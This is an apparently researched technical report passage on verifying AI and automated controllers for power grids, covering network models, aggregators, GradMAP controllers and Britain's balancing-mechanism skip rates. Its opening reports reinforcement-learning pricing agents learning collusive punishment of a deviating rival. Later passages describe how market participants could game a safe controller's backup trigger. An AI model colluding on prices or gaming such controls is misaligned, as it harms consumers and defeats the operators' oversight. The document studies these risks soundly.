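1. They forced one agent to maximise its immediate profit. In two cases rivals cut their prices, which reduced the deviating agent's profit, and later raised them again. This looks like punishment followed by forgiveness.
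2. They retrained the agents with little memory and little weight on future profit. The punishment disappeared in both cases, but prices did not consistently fall.
3. They let the agents take turns choosing their best immediate response. In the same two cases profits rose at first and then generally dropped below the level the agents had learned to sustain.

The third case failed all three tests, and its high prices probably came from the network alone. The second test suggests that line limits also accounted for much of the mark-up in the other two cases.

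The study shows that collusion of this kind is possible, but not how common it would be. Demand and costs never changed, which makes coordination easier to learn. During training, the software that evaluated each agent's choices could also use joint market information, which competing companies would not normally share. Seredyński and Tsaousoglou call the results an alarm bell rather than conclusive evidence.

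Zhang and colleagues studied companies that each used one agent to trade in a local energy market and another to trade in the flexibility and balancing markets that followed. When a company's two agents coordinated, they accepted higher costs in the first market to save more in the later ones, and profits rose by 40.6% on average. This is arbitrage, not collusion, and can be legitimate. But constraint gaming also involves trading across successive markets, and training an agent only on total profit does nothing to discourage it.

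Such agents also make enforcement harder. FERC's rule against manipulation requires proof of intent or something close to it, which is hard to show if a company only told its software to maximise profit. The British licence condition on constraints is easier to apply, because Ofgem could find EP SHB in breach without evidence of intent.

### Whether a safety specification should cover money

On 8 January 2025 balancing cost £20 million, compared with a daily average of £4.6 million in 2024. Ofgem agreed that NESO had met its reserve requirements, with at least 3.7 GW of spare capacity. The day was a success for safety and would have met a specification limited to physical security. A hard limit on prices could have made the grid less safe, because a controller forbidden to pay more than £1,000 per megawatt-hour would have had to replace the two expensive plants or run with less reserve. It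 makes more sense for unusual costs to trigger an investigation than to block a dispatch plan.

Declared capabilities are different because the physical proof depends on them. InterGen's false notices made tight margins appear even tighter, according to Current±, so the operator bought power it didn't need, which was expensive but erred on the side of caution. Overstated capability is more dangerous. If wind farms expected to produce 10 GW all overstate their output by 10%, an operator that believes them will be about 900 MW short.

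British battery operators providing frequency response can mark a battery as "disarmed", or deliberately out of service, to avoid a penalty for not responding when frequency falls. ESS News' *Ofgem approves rule changes for UK frequency response markets* (2026) reports a new penalty for doing this without an instruction from NESO. A verifier should treat declared capabilities as uncertain and rely only on what tests or past performance support.

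Manipulation can also endanger supply by damaging the finances of the companies involved. In California, utilities had to buy power at soaring wholesale prices and resell it at frozen retail prices. The largest, Pacific Gas and Electric, went bankrupt in April 2001. Unpaid generators had already begun to shut down, which contributed to that year's rolling blackouts.

A guaranteed-safe controller could give firms a new way to game the market, because switching to its backup plan changes who earns money. In the city example, demand above 390 MW triggers a backup that moves 50 MW of output from A to B. If B's owner also runs a factory in the city, then when demand is 388 MW the owner could trigger the backup by switching on 3 MW of machinery. If B is still charging £200 for power that costs £60, the extra 50 MW would add £7,000 an hour to its profit, while the grid stayed within its limits.

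## Local networks and millions of small devices

One household uses too little power to trigger a national backup plan, but six households charging cars at once can push the voltage on their street below its limit. The street's wires are part of a *distribution network*, which carries power from the high-voltage grid to customers. A verifier needs a different model for this network.

### How local networks differ

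Power travels in three *phases*, three waves a third of a cycle apart. On the high-voltage grid, the phases carry nearly equal loads. Many homes connect to only one phase, so a street can be overloaded on one while the other two have spare capacity. Local cables also have high resistance relative to their reactance, so active power changes the voltage on a street, whereas on a transmission line it mainly changes the voltage angle between the two ends.

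Operators know less about these networks too. A street may have one meter at its transformer or none, which is too few for state estimation. Records can show the wrong cable, or a house on the wrong phase. Customers own most of the devices, so nobody can instruct a car charger the way NESO instructs a power station.

For a line from bus $n$ to bus $m$, Mylonas, Varvarigos and Tsaousoglou (2025), in *Safe Bottom-Up Flexibility Provision from Distributed Energy Resources*, use the branch-flow equation

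$$v_m = v_n - 2(RP + XQ) + (R^2 + X^2)\,\ell,$$

where $v$ is the square of the voltage, $\ell$ the square of the current, $R$ and $X$ the line's resistance and reactance, and $P$ and $Q$ the power entering at $n$. The linear version drops the last term and ignores losses, so $P$ and $Q$ become the power delivered at $m$:

$$v_m \approx v_n - 2(RP + XQ).$$

A linear model ignores losses, so it always overestimates the voltage. It can therefore flag high-voltage violations that don't exist and miss real low-voltage ones.

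Suppose ten houses share one phase at the end of a street and use 1 kW each. The transformer supplies 240 V, and the cable has a resistance of 0.1 ohms (half of it in the return wire) and negligible reactance. The lowest voltage allowed is 216.2 V, 6% below the nominal 230 V. Each car charger adds 7 kW.

| Chargers on | Voltage, linear equation | Voltage, full equation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 235.8 V | 235.8 V |
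| 6 | 217.3 V | 215.9 V |
| 7 | 214.0 V | 212.2 V |

With six chargers on, only the linear equation gives a voltage within the street's limit. A wrong record causes a larger error. If the other two phases each serve ten similar houses and the six chargers are spread evenly across the three phases, the voltage is about 235 V, partly because balanced currents cancel in the return wire. An operator whose records wrongly showed that arrangement would expect 235 V when customers were getting 216 V.

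### What an aggregator promises

An *aggregator* is a company that controls many small devices and sells their combined response, for example 5 MW less demand between 5 and 6 p.m. In *A Novel Multiagent Flexibility Aggregation Framework* (2023), local estimators assess what the devices can offer, partly to protect privacy. The aggregator chooses which estimators to include in its day-ahead offers.

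Adding up the devices' ratings overstates what a group can do. Suppose one battery holds 5 kWh, another holds 15 kWh, and each can deliver 5 kW. The totals, 10 kW and 20 kWh, imply that the pair can deliver 10 kW for two hours. But at that rate the small battery is empty after one hour, and the pair can then deliver only 5 kW.

The exact set of power profiles that the devices can produce together is hard to calculate for many devices over many time steps. As with a convex restriction, an approximation is safe to sell from only if it lies inside this set. Yihong Zhou, a power systems researcher at Oxford, has a method that also requires the devices to deliver what was sold with a stated probability. It applies this requirement to an approximation of the whole group instead of to each device, so it takes about as much computation as a method that ignores uncertainty.

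The probability that an aggregator delivers the power it promises depends heavily on whether devices fail independently. If each of 1,000 homes has an independent 90% chance of delivering 1 kW, the aggregator can promise about 870 kW with 99.9% confidence. If they all rely on one cloud service that is down 1% of the time, the aggregator can't promise even 1 kW with that confidence.

For over a century, grids have depended on millions of small consumers using electricity independently, which keeps their combined demand smooth. Bashir, Sherwood and colleagues (2026) call this load diversity in *From Barrier to Bridge*. A shared price signal or software update removes it by making devices act together. If a cheap tariff starts at midnight and 257,000 chargers of 7 kW switch on in the same second, frequency falls as if the grid had lost an 1,800 MW power station. With a random delay of up to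 ten minutes for each charger, demand would instead rise by about 3 MW per second.

### The rebound after a reduction

Reducing demand often only postpones it. Zhou, Zeng and Morstyn (2026), in *GradMAP*, model a house with a heat pump as

$$T_{t+1} = T_t + \frac{\Delta t}{C}\left(\frac{T_{\text{out}} - T_t}{R} + \text{COP} \times P_t\right),$$

where $T$ is the indoor temperature, $C$ the heat needed to warm the house by one degree, $R$ its insulation, $P$ the electrical power and COP the heat produced per unit of electricity.

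A house with heat capacity $C$ = 4 kWh per degree, thermal resistance $R$ = 5 degrees per kilowatt and a heat pump with a COP of 3 needs 1 kW of electricity to stay at 20°C when it is 5°C outside. If an aggregator switches the heat pump off for an hour, the house cools to 19.25°C, and returning it to 20°C over the next hour takes 1.95 kW. Nearly all the demand comes back, so the switch-off saves only 0.05 kWh.

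Ordinary thermostats make the rebound sharper. If 100,000 homes cut their demand by 100 MW for an hour, and each heat pump then runs at its maximum of 3 kW until the house is warm, the homes draw 200 MW more than normal for about half an hour. An operator buying the reduction also needs a promise about the recovery. Zhou and colleagues partly address this by setting end-of-day targets for indoor temperature and battery charge, but demand can still rebound within the day.

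### SAGEflex and its test problems

SAGEflex was the University of Oxford's project under ARIA's programme. Oxford's *SAGEflex* lists the project's dates as 27 February 2025 to 26 May 2026. The project's three objectives were to create a series of test problems of increasing size, build a software platform for training and comparing learned controllers, and extend that platform to work with ARIA's "gatekeeper", the checker that approves or rejects an AI system's actions. Oxford also promised rigorous safety specifications in its launch announcement, *SAGEflex project to address lack of rigorous AI safeguarding*.

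The approach was *multi-agent reinforcement learning*, in which many controllers learn by trial and error to act well together. In earlier work at Oxford, Charbonnier (2023) reported in *Multi-agent reinforcement learning for the coordination of residential energy flexibility* that such controllers could make voltage problems 43% less likely than with no coordination, though some other costs increased.

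Training and testing need an enormous number of power flow calculations. *JAX-Based Batched AC Power Flow for GPU Acceleration and AI Ecosystem Integration* (Zhou, Cope and colleagues, 2026) describes a solver that runs many cases at once on a graphics processor (GPU). It was 14.3 times as fast as the best result on a conventional processor for a 2,224-node model of Britain's transmission network, and 12.9 times as fast for a European low-voltage network with 2,724 phase connections. On the low-voltage network, its voltages matched those from standard software to within 0.00001 per unit. Those speeds needed a data-centre GPU, and on a workstation GPU the low-voltage case could take longer than on the conventional processor.

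### How GradMAP trains a thousand controllers

GradMAP gives every home its own small neural network, which has a single hidden layer of 16 units and controls one device. The networks don't communicate during operation. Every 15 minutes, each network sets its device's power using eight local inputs, including the time, the electricity price, the device's state and the voltage at the home's connection.

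The coordination happens during training, on one computer with a full model of the network:

1. Simulate a batch of 500 days, solving the three-phase power flow at every step.
2. Add up the operating cost and the violations, each violation multiplied by a penalty weight $\lambda$.
3. Calculate how a small change in each device's action would alter that total. The method differentiates the equations that the final voltages satisfy, which avoids tracing back through every iteration of the solver.
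4. Reuse those gradients for 80 updates of the neural networks, with a penalty that discourages the actions from moving far from the ones simulated.
5. After every ten batches, raise each weight in proportion to the remaining violation, $\lambda \leftarrow \lambda + 150\,\mathcal{V}$, where $\mathcal{V}$ is the average violation of that type.

The full schedule comes to 100,000 simulated days, and training took 15 minutes on a workstation GPU.

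The main test used a standard 123-bus network with 334 batteries, 333 heat pumps and 333 small generators. Smaller tests had 10 agents on a 13-bus network and 100 on a reduced European low-voltage network. The controllers trained on a year of data, then ran through the following January. Their costs were about 12% lower than those of a simple baseline in which batteries stay idle, heat pumps hold a constant temperature and generators run at full power.

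GradMAP reached a given cost three to five times as fast as a version that recalculated its gradients for every update. One standard reinforcement learning method failed to learn effectively with 1,000 agents, and another needed too much computation to run at that size.

### Measured safety and proved safety

Zhou and colleagues give detailed voltages for one of the January days, with limits of 0.95 and 1.05 per unit:

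| | Trained on prices only | Trained with voltage penalties |
|---|---|---|
| Highest voltage, phase 1 | 1.0810 | 1.0581 |
| Highest voltage, phase 2 | 1.0489 | 1.0550 |
| Highest voltage, phase 3 | 1.0862 | 1.0595 |
| Worst violation | 0.0362 | 0.0095 |
| Cost for the day | $4,452 | $4,724 |

The penalties cut the worst violation by about three quarters and raised the cost by 6%. They also moved phase 2 from just inside its limit to outside it, probably because the penalty counts only the worst point on the network at each moment, so training can lower the peak on one phase by letting another rise.

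*Power Systems Control*, a page by the Power Systems Architecture Lab, the Oxford group behind the project, describes these as "safe agent policies". In testing, they were safer than controllers trained on price alone, but they are not provably safe. No verifier could certify them against the 1.05 limit on this model, because the voltage exceeded that limit on the test day. It stayed within a looser limit of 1.06, but proving that it always would requires bounding the voltage for every combination of household demand, sunshine, temperature and price, with all 1,000 neural networks responding. GradMAP includes no such calculation.

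The Power Systems Architecture Lab's *ARIA SAGEflex* lists two key outputs, GradMAP and a study of data centres, and describes neither as a gatekeeper. The project has made the test problems and the training fast, but has not yet published the safeguard it set out to connect them to.

### Data centres and frequency response

Zhou and Morstyn's data-centre study applies the same idea to GPUs. A data centre can lower the power caps on its GPUs when frequency falls, using reinforcement learning to decide how to spread the reduction. Oxford University Innovation, which licenses the technology, says in *GridFlexDC* that a 1 GW site could offer 500 MW of response and earn £17 million a year in Britain, with computing delayed by 0.08%. The delay is small because the grid rarely calls on the service. Britain activated less than 1% of such capacity in 2024.

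The demonstrations were far smaller. Zhou's slides in *Multiscale Power-Grid Intelligence for AI Data Centres* show one GPU following a fast-changing power target and 50 together following it more smoothly, with a new command every half second. To meet Dynamic Containment's one-second deadline, the system would have to detect the frequency drop and send the command within one or two updates. A 1 GW site would have about a million GPUs, all depending on the same control software.

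A live trial in London used 96 GPUs and different software. National Grid's *UK-first trial of AI Grid Technology* reports that the GPUs cut their power demand by more than a third in under a minute. EPRI, a research institute that took part, reports a 30% cut in under 40 seconds. That speed would suit Quick Reserve but is much too slow for frequency response.

Data centre demand can also rebound, because postponed computing work joins a queue. *A Dynamic Model and Stability Analysis of a Grid-Interactive Data Center* (2026) models this backlog and finds that reacting more strongly to grid frequency does not always improve the overall response. Data centres can also cause disturbances. In *Multiscale Grid Intelligence to Fight AI Data Centre Grid Defection*, Morstyn, Zhou and Whitfield point to large swings in demand when many GPUs start or stop training together.

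### Shields, feedback and fixed limits

A *shield* is a safety filter like the one that Albustami and colleagues tested, but here it corrects the proposals of many small controllers. In the version by Mylonas and colleagues, a regression model learns from past data to predict the voltage at every bus, so the owners of the devices need no map of the network. If $a$ is the list of proposed actions, the shield finds the closest list $a'$ whose predicted voltages are all within limits:

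$$\min_{a'} \|a' - a\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \underline{V} \le f(o, a') \le \overline{V},$$

where $o$ is what the controllers observe and $f$ the prediction. The researchers describe this as ensuring that voltages stay within limits, but it ensures this only for the predictions. On the street above, a shield using the linear equation would predict 217.3 V and leave all six chargers on. A real guarantee would need a proven bound on the prediction error, subtracted from the limits as a margin. Somebody also has to collect every device's proposal before any of them can act.

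*Online feedback optimisation* measures the voltages instead of predicting them. The controller estimates how each device affects the voltages, takes a step towards the cheapest acceptable setting, then measures again. On the street, it would measure 215.9 V and, even with the linear equation, calculate a cut of about 0.6 kW across the six chargers, enough to bring the voltage back just above 216.2 V.

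Klein-Helmkamp, Berger and colleagues (2025), in *Momentum-Accelerated Online Feedback Optimization for Power System Flexibility*, simulated a feedback controller on a medium-voltage test network. The controller corrected an initial voltage violation in one step, and did so again after a 1.5 MW wind plant disconnected. But it acts only after the voltage has left its allowed range, and it needs meters in the right places.

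Fixed limits for each device are the easiest to prove safe. The street's cable can deliver 51.4 kW before the voltage falls to 216.2 V. If the ten houses together never use more than 10 kW for everything else, each could have a charger capped at 4.1 kW. One calculation with every charger at its cap covers all the other cases, because on a single phase more demand always means less voltage. With three phases, load on one can raise the voltage on another, so the worst case is harder to find. The drawback of fixed limits is slower charging. If only two cars are plugged in, each still gets 4.1 kW, although the cable could supply both at 7 kW.

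| Method | Needs in operation | What could be proved | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shield | Every device's proposal and a voltage model | Limits hold if the model's error stays within a bound | Errors in the model |
| Feedback | Live measurements and approximate sensitivities | Voltages return to their range, if the controller is stable | Acts after the violation |
| Fixed limits | Nothing beyond the device itself | Limits hold for any behaviour within the caps | Wasted capacity |

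The methods can work together, with fixed caps as the backup when measurements or communications fail. A design presented at the Wind & Solar Workshop already combines legally required household flexibility with voluntary use of home batteries.

### Whether local guarantees add up

The proof for the capped street assumed 240 V at the transformer. If demand from neighbouring streets lowers that to 235 V, the same 51 kW leaves the last house at 211 V. The proofs for separate streets can be combined only if the upstream network is guaranteed to supply 240 V at the transformers while every street draws its full allowance.

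Klein-Helmkamp and colleagues arrange their controllers in a similar hierarchy. Each controller follows a power target set by the layer above, within its own voltage limits and the flexibility available below it. They tested this in simulation with two low-voltage networks under one medium-voltage network.

Small risks also add up across many streets. If each of 10,000 streets has a 99.9% chance of being within its limits, about ten are outside them at any moment. If the streets are independent, a 99% chance that all of them are within limits requires each street's chance of failure to be no more than about one in a million.

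Local and national guarantees can also conflict. When frequency falls, an aggregator may tell 1,000 home batteries to discharge 5 kW each. If that pushes local voltages too high, street-level shields will cut the discharge, and the national operator may get only 3 MW of the 5 MW it paid for. Without shields, nearby solar inverters might disconnect, as small solar units did in Spain. The national proof should count only the response that local limits allow.

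Frequency depends on the combined demand of all the streets, so proving that each street's voltage stays within limits is not enough to protect it. Ten thousand streets with ten capped chargers each stay within their voltage limits whether every charger is off or on, but a shared signal that switches them all on adds 410 MW at once. Each street, or each aggregator, would also need a limit on how fast its demand can change. An operator could go further and treat all the devices that run one company's software as a single component under the N-1 rule, but someone would have to keep a record of which devices those are.

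## Great Britain's balancing mechanism and its skip rates

NESO does much of its balancing through the *balancing mechanism*, a market in which it pays power stations, batteries and groups of smaller devices to depart from their own schedules. Battery owners complain that the control room often passes over their cheaper power. NESO now publishes how often this happens, which provides an unusually detailed record of the decisions a guaranteed-safe controller would take over.

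### From notified output to payment

Each participant tells NESO its planned output, which becomes final at *gate closure*, an hour before each half-hour delivery period starts. It also sets prices for changing that output. An *offer* is the price it charges for each extra megawatt-hour, and a *bid* is the price it will pay for each megawatt-hour it cuts. It can submit up to five of each, along with physical limits such as its lowest stable output and the notice it needs to start.

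NESO accepts all or part of an offer or bid by sending an instruction, and each participant trades at the price it submitted. Suppose a gas-fired power station has notified 300 MW and offers more at £130/MWh. If NESO raises it to 350 MW for half an hour, the station supplies an extra 25 MWh and earns £3,250. Bids can be negative, because a wind farm that loses its subsidy when it stops generating will want to be paid to stop.

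According to NESO, the average accepted offer in July 2026 cost £173.95 per megawatt-hour and the average accepted bid brought in £16.56. At those prices, moving one megawatt-hour of generation from one side of a bottleneck to the other costs about £157.

NESO has asked the industry about reforming these arrangements. *Response to NESO Call for Input on Balancing Settlement and Dispatch* (2026), from the energy companies' trade association, Energy UK, defends generators' right to schedule themselves and supports moving gate closure closer to delivery. That would give participants better forecasts but leave less time to compute a plan and check a proof.

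### Energy actions and system actions

An *energy action* corrects a national shortage or surplus of electricity, and in principle any unit can provide it. A *system action* deals with a network limit, voltage or inertia, so the unit's location or type matters. For example, when the lines from Scotland to England are full, a cheap Scottish battery can't help with a shortage in England.

System actions cost far more. Balancing cost £302 million in July 2026, £45 million above a benchmark that NESO calculates from wholesale prices and wind. Reserve, response and other energy costs came to £80.9 million, which leaves about £221 million for constraints, including £40.8 million for voltage. Summer maintenance had reduced capacity on parts of the network. With record sunshine, solar panels on local networks also displaced conventional generators, and NESO had to pay some of those generators to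 run anyway for voltage control and inertia.

NESO forecast balancing costs of £392 million for October, including £311 million for constraints. The annual total may reach £8 billion in 2030, according to pv magazine's *Grid balancing costs up 10% in Great Britain*. NESO considers new lines the most effective long-term remedy, but building them requires outages that initially worsen the constraints.

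### How NESO counts a skip

A *skip* occurs when the control room accepts a unit although a cheaper one was available. Suppose NESO needs 10 MWh of extra energy in one five-minute period and has three offers:

| Unit | Available | Price per MWh | Cheapest plan | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battery | 4 MWh | £90 | 4 MWh | 0 |
| Pumped storage | 6 MWh | £110 | 6 MWh | 6 MWh |
| Gas station | 10 MWh | £130 | 0 | 4 MWh |
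| Total cost | | | £1,020 | £1,180 |

The control room has skipped 4 of the 10 MWh, so the *skip rate* is 40%. It would be 40% whether the gas station charged £111 or £1,000, because the rate measures energy, not money.

Many cheap offers are unusable in practice. NESO's *Skip Rate Methodology & Implementation guide* (2024) therefore removes some volume in stages before it compares prices:

| Stage | What NESO removes |
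|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing |
| 1 | Offers from wind farms, which can't produce more on request |
| 2 | Units that need very long notice, and units whose use would worsen an active network constraint |
| 3 | Actions that the control room took for system reasons |
| 4 | Actions that would reverse an instruction already given |
| 5 | Idle units with a notice period, minimum run time or minimum time off of 31 minutes or more, and pumped storage that would have to switch directly between pumping and generating |

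A later stage 6 also removes units that provide a mandatory form of frequency response, or that NESO has moved into position to provide it. The headline skip rate uses stage 5 and covers energy actions only. Its denominator is the volume *in merit*, meaning the volume from the cheapest available units that together match the energy the control room accepted. In July 2026 NESO skipped 241 of the 615 GWh in merit, or 39%.

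The measured skip rate can vary widely with the definition used. Energy-Storage.News' *UK* (2023) reports a trade body's estimate that the operator skipped large batteries 80% of the time between November 2022 and May 2023. A dataset from National Grid ESO, which then ran the control room, gave reasons for actions taken out of price order and left fewer than 1% of actions each month unexplained. Both figures can be correct because the 80% estimate can include skips that the operator had a reason for.

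### The record since January 2025

Kirk Wilson, Echbima and colleagues (2026), in *Dispatch Efficiency Beyond Energy*, give the monthly rates up to May. The July figures come from NESO's monthly report:

| | January | February | March | April | May | July |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 43% | 41% | 38% | 42% | 39% | 42% |
| 2026 | 31% | 29% | 30% | 31% | 30% | 39% |

The skip rate had fallen to 32% by December 2025. In Dyke (2026), *Skip Rate Reduction Target*, NESO's director of system operations set a target average of 30% for January to June 2026. The actual average was 31%, because the rate rose to 35% in June.

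The overall skip rate was only 2.4 percentage points lower in July 2026 than in July 2025, although NESO had become better at dispatching units other than batteries. The skip rate for those units together fell from 41% to 31%. The skip rate for batteries stayed at about 44% while their share of the in-merit volume rose from 28% to 61%, which limited the overall improvement.

Modo Energy, a research firm that tracks battery revenues, calculates that NESO accepted only 5% of in-merit battery offers in August 2026, less than half the rate of a year earlier, although those offers were £35 per megawatt-hour cheaper than gas. This figure is not comparable with the official acceptance rate, which was 55% in July. Modo Energy probably divides by all the in-merit energy that batteries offered, while the official rate divides by the amount NESO could have used. If batteries offer 100 MWh more cheaply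 than gas, and NESO needs 10 MWh and takes 5 MWh from batteries, the first method gives 5% and the second gives 50%.

### The owners' complaint and NESO's reply

ESS News' *Lower skip rates for UK battery storage but NESO plans further reform* (2026) recounts that battery developers wrote an open letter in 2024 claiming that the control room ignored them in favour of more expensive gas plants. Modo Energy's *Battery skip rates in the Balancing Mechanism are worsening in 2026* (2026) finds that batteries offered more than twice as much energy in summer 2026 as in summer 2025, but NESO took almost exactly the same amount in both summers.

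NESO reports that the battery volume it accepted in merit rose from 77 to 208 GWh between the two Julys. Both claims can be true because NESO's total includes bids, which batteries were using to buy cheap energy through the mechanism and charge. Bids made up about 70% of the accepted battery volume in July 2026.

NESO gives several reasons for the worse rates in June and July. Control room staff may have committed slower plants early to be sure of meeting demand, and kept batteries in reserve for flexibility nearer the time. When conditions changed, the plants were already running and the batteries went unused. NESO also mentions periods of low or negative prices. This is harder to reconcile with Modo Energy's count of 28 hours of negative day-ahead prices that summer, about half as many as in 2025.

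The official method also makes batteries' skip rate look higher relative to that of gas plants. A gas plant that is off and needs two hours' notice can't count as skipped. But a nearly empty battery could, because the method in use in July ignored how much energy a battery held. The 26% rate for large gas plants therefore mostly covers plants that were already running.

### What the skips cost

Skips add little to the cost of balancing, so removing them is not a strong argument for automation. LCP Delta's *Materiality of skip rates* (2025), a consultancy's check of NESO's calculations, puts the cost of energy skips at £26.56 million for January to September 2025, or about £35 million a year at that rate. In August 2025 the skip rate was 36%, but skips cost £2.5 million, about 1% of a balancing bill that NESO put at £236 million.

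Even this is probably an overestimate, because the calculation assumes that the control room knew in advance exactly how much energy it would need. It also treats each five-minute period separately, so a battery can "deliver" energy it no longer has. NESO's *Dispatch Transparency Forum Q&A Document* reports that limiting each battery to one cycle a day reduces the cost by about 25%.

Skips reduced large gas stations' net revenue from the mechanism by £11.2 million, so gas plants did not profit overall at the expense of batteries. Pumped storage gained £15.6 million. Batteries lost £6.5 million on offers and paid NESO £8.4 million less for energy on the bid side. They did not necessarily come out ahead, because they also missed the chance to buy that energy cheaply.

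The estimate leaves out system actions, which LCP Delta considers a major omission. NESO's *Skip Rates Behind Active Thermal Constraints* (2026) describes how to measure skips among actions that relieve overloaded lines. It groups units by the active constraints they lie between and finds the cheapest units that could have done the same job, assuming that every unit in a group relieves the constraint equally well. One respondent called this "a complex heuristic" and asked for a linear programme instead, but NESO preferred to stay consistent with its existing measure. A linear programme would produce a certificate that anyone with the data could check, like the £10,800 bound in the two-generator city.

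### What the Open Balancing Platform automates

Dyke's *Positive progress on skip rates and next steps* reports over 200,000 balancing actions in June 2026, or more than four a minute. The *Open Balancing Platform*, software that NESO introduced in December 2023, makes much of this volume possible. It calculates which batteries and small units to use and can send hundreds of instructions with one command. Previously, an engineer who needed 50 MW could get it much faster from one gas power station than from ten small batteries.

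Battery dispatch volume has risen more than tenfold since the launch, though the battery fleet has grown too. According to NESO's *Skip rates*, the platform handles only batteries and small units so far. Advice on the other units still comes from older software, which NESO expects to replace by 2027.

NESO's *Dispatch Transparency Forum* (2026) summarises the 33 recommendations of an independent review of the control room. The review recommended measures including common data standards, language models for business processes and automatically completed reports, because the complexity of the job "will soon exceed un-aided human cognitive capacity". These tools would help engineers, but none would produce a proof that a dispatch plan is safe.

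### Which skips a better computer could remove

NESO's *Skip Rate RCA Outcomes* reports a study of 25 possible causes, which finished its main work in April 2026. It rated each one's effect as weak, moderate or strong, where "strong" can mean as little as two percentage points of the skip rate. The causes fall into four groups according to what would remove them:

| Remedy | Cause of skips | Effect |
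|---|---|---|
| Better computation | Separate dispatch of different control room zones | Strong |
| | Advice from the older dispatch software | Moderate |
| Better data | Errors in wind forecasts | Moderate |
| | Failed communication links with units | Moderate |
| Written rules | Keeping spare capacity before the evening peak | Moderate |
| | Individual engineers' choices | Weak |
| None needed | Holding units for mandatory frequency response | Strong |
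| | Protecting reserve that NESO has already bought | Strong |

The zones are the clearest case for better computation. NESO divides units into zones such as North, South, Battery and Pumped Storage, partly to share out the work and partly to suit its existing algorithm. Because these zones don't match the network's bottlenecks, an engineer can accept an expensive unit in one zone while a cheaper one in another goes unused. A single optimisation across all the zones would avoid this, and a solver fast enough to finish in time could do it without AI.

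The most important missing data is how much energy each battery holds. Without it, an engineer has good reason to prefer a gas-fired power station that can certainly run for the next two hours. A new rule required storage owners to start declaring by 5 November 2026 how much energy their units can deliver or absorb.

Skips based on judgement are harder to classify. In the three-unit example, suppose the battery holds only 4 MWh, and an hour later NESO needs another 4 MWh when the cheapest alternative costs £300/MWh. Saving the battery costs £160 now and avoids £840 later. The skip was the right decision, but the official measure still counts it. If the evening is milder than expected and the extra energy isn't needed, the £160 is wasted. An optimiser could weigh the two outcomes, but somebody would first have to specify how much the control room would pay for such insurance.

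The study could not determine how much of the total each group explains, because its combined analysis of many causes was inconclusive. Nobody yet knows, therefore, what share of July's 39% a better algorithm would have removed.

### When the cheapest action costs more

Minimising cost in each period is a poor target, as an example with storage behind a bottleneck shows. Suppose a battery and a gas station are each due to send out 50 MWh in the next hour, but the line can carry only 50 MWh in total. The battery bids to pay NESO £80/MWh to be turned down, the gas station bids £60/MWh, and replacement energy from beyond the bottleneck costs £120/MWh. Turning down the battery costs NESO a net £2,000 and turning down the gas station costs £3,000, so in price order NESO would turn down the battery.

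But the battery is still full, so its owner sells the same energy again for the following hour. If the bottleneck lasts three hours, NESO pays £2,000 each hour, or £6,000 in total. If NESO had turned down the gas station in the first hour, it would have paid £3,000 in total, because the battery would have emptied, leaving room on the line for the gas station afterwards.

Kirk Wilson and colleagues estimate that this *repetitive re-trading* added £58 million to £98 million to balancing costs in 2025, more than all the energy skips did. They call it a rational, non-malicious response to the rules, unlike deliberate constraint gaming. Engineers sometimes turn down a more expensive generator to break the cycle, and NESO records that as a skip. A consultation that closed on 26 November 2026 covered possible rules, including turning down generation before storage and limiting how often NESO turns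 down the same battery while a constraint lasts.

### What a specification would have to include

A verifier that approved the cheapest plan for each five-minute period would approve the re-trading cycle. To avoid this, the specification would have to cover cost over a whole day and assign a value to the energy left in storage at the end. The world model would also have to predict how owners respond to being turned down. NESO considered adding such predictions to its engineers' price lists, but concluded that current technology can't predict market behaviour in real time. A checker can enforce a simple rule such as "generation before storage", though such a rule is less precise.

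The N-1, inertia and reserve requirements would be hard constraints, along with each unit's notice period and minimum run time. Proving that a plan satisfies voltage limits is easier than proving it is the cheapest plan that does, which requires knowing the effect of every alternative. NESO leaves voltage and inertia out of its new method for this reason, because they are so local that it finds it very hard to identify what else the control room could have done.

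Some requirements are matters of policy. Battery owners asked for equal skip rates across technologies, and other respondents asked about a carbon measure. Dyke rejected targets for both in February 2026. Dyke's reason for rejecting a carbon target was that NESO must dispatch economically and prices should already reflect carbon. An automated dispatcher that only minimised cost would have the same policy choices built in.

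The controller would also need instructions for when its own systems are unavailable. On 7 July 2026, planned maintenance took NESO's main scheduling and dispatch software out of service for 206 minutes. The control room had prepared for the outage, and there were no reportable frequency or voltage excursions that month.

Outsiders would have trouble checking the result. NESO doesn't publish the network constraint data behind its skip rates, because the data is sensitive and market rules restrict its release. Some old contracts with pumped storage stations also forbid disclosure. A regulator could access everything and run the checker itself, but a battery owner would have to take the certificate on trust.

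The control room's records may also be incomplete. NESO's *Operational Transparency Forum* (2026) announced an external investigation in August 2026 after a whistleblower made allegations about operational decisions and record-keeping. NESO is withholding its June figures for frequency and voltage excursions until the investigation and a review by Ofgem are complete. The allegations are unproven, but developers who want to learn the control room's unwritten rules from its past decisions would need to know that its records are accurate.

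## Existing automatic control and the authority to automate more

In Britain's balancing mechanism, an engineer gives the command even when software has chosen the units. Other parts of a grid act without human approval, such as the relays that disconnected about a million British customers in August 2019. Regulators have also approved automatic systems that adjust generators every few seconds or disconnect them in an emergency, and the conditions attached to those approvals suggest what requirements an AI controller would have to meet.

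### Automatic generation control

North America's large grids consist of many areas, each with an organisation responsible for balancing its own supply and demand. Because the areas share one frequency, a fall in frequency doesn't reveal which of them is short of power. Each therefore calculates its *area control error* (ACE) every few seconds, using a formula in NERC's *Balancing Authority Control* (2015):

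$$\text{ACE} = (NI_A - NI_S) - 10B\,(F_A - F_S) - I_{ME}.$$

$NI_A$ and $NI_S$ are the area's actual and scheduled net exports in megawatts, $F_A$ and $F_S$ are the actual and scheduled frequency, and $I_{ME}$ corrects for known meter errors. The *frequency bias* $B$ is a negative number, in megawatts per 0.1 Hz, that represents how strongly the area responds to frequency. The factor of 10 converts $B$ to megawatts per hertz.

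Suppose an area with a bias of −50 is exporting 500 MW as scheduled when it loses a 70 MW generator. Frequency falls from 60 to 59.98 Hz. The area's other generators respond with 10 MW and its neighbours supply 60 MW, so its exports drop to 440 MW. With no meter error,

$$\text{ACE} = (440 - 500) - 10(-50)(59.98 - 60) = -60 - 10 = -70 \text{ MW},$$

which is exactly the output it lost. The neighbours are exporting 60 MW more than scheduled. If their combined bias is −300, their ACE is 60 − 60 = 0, so their controllers leave their generators alone.

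*Automatic generation control* then corrects the error. If one generator is assigned 60% of the work and another 40%, the software signals them to raise output by 42 MW and 28 MW, respectively. In practice, the bias settings only approximate each area's real response, so the division of work is less exact.

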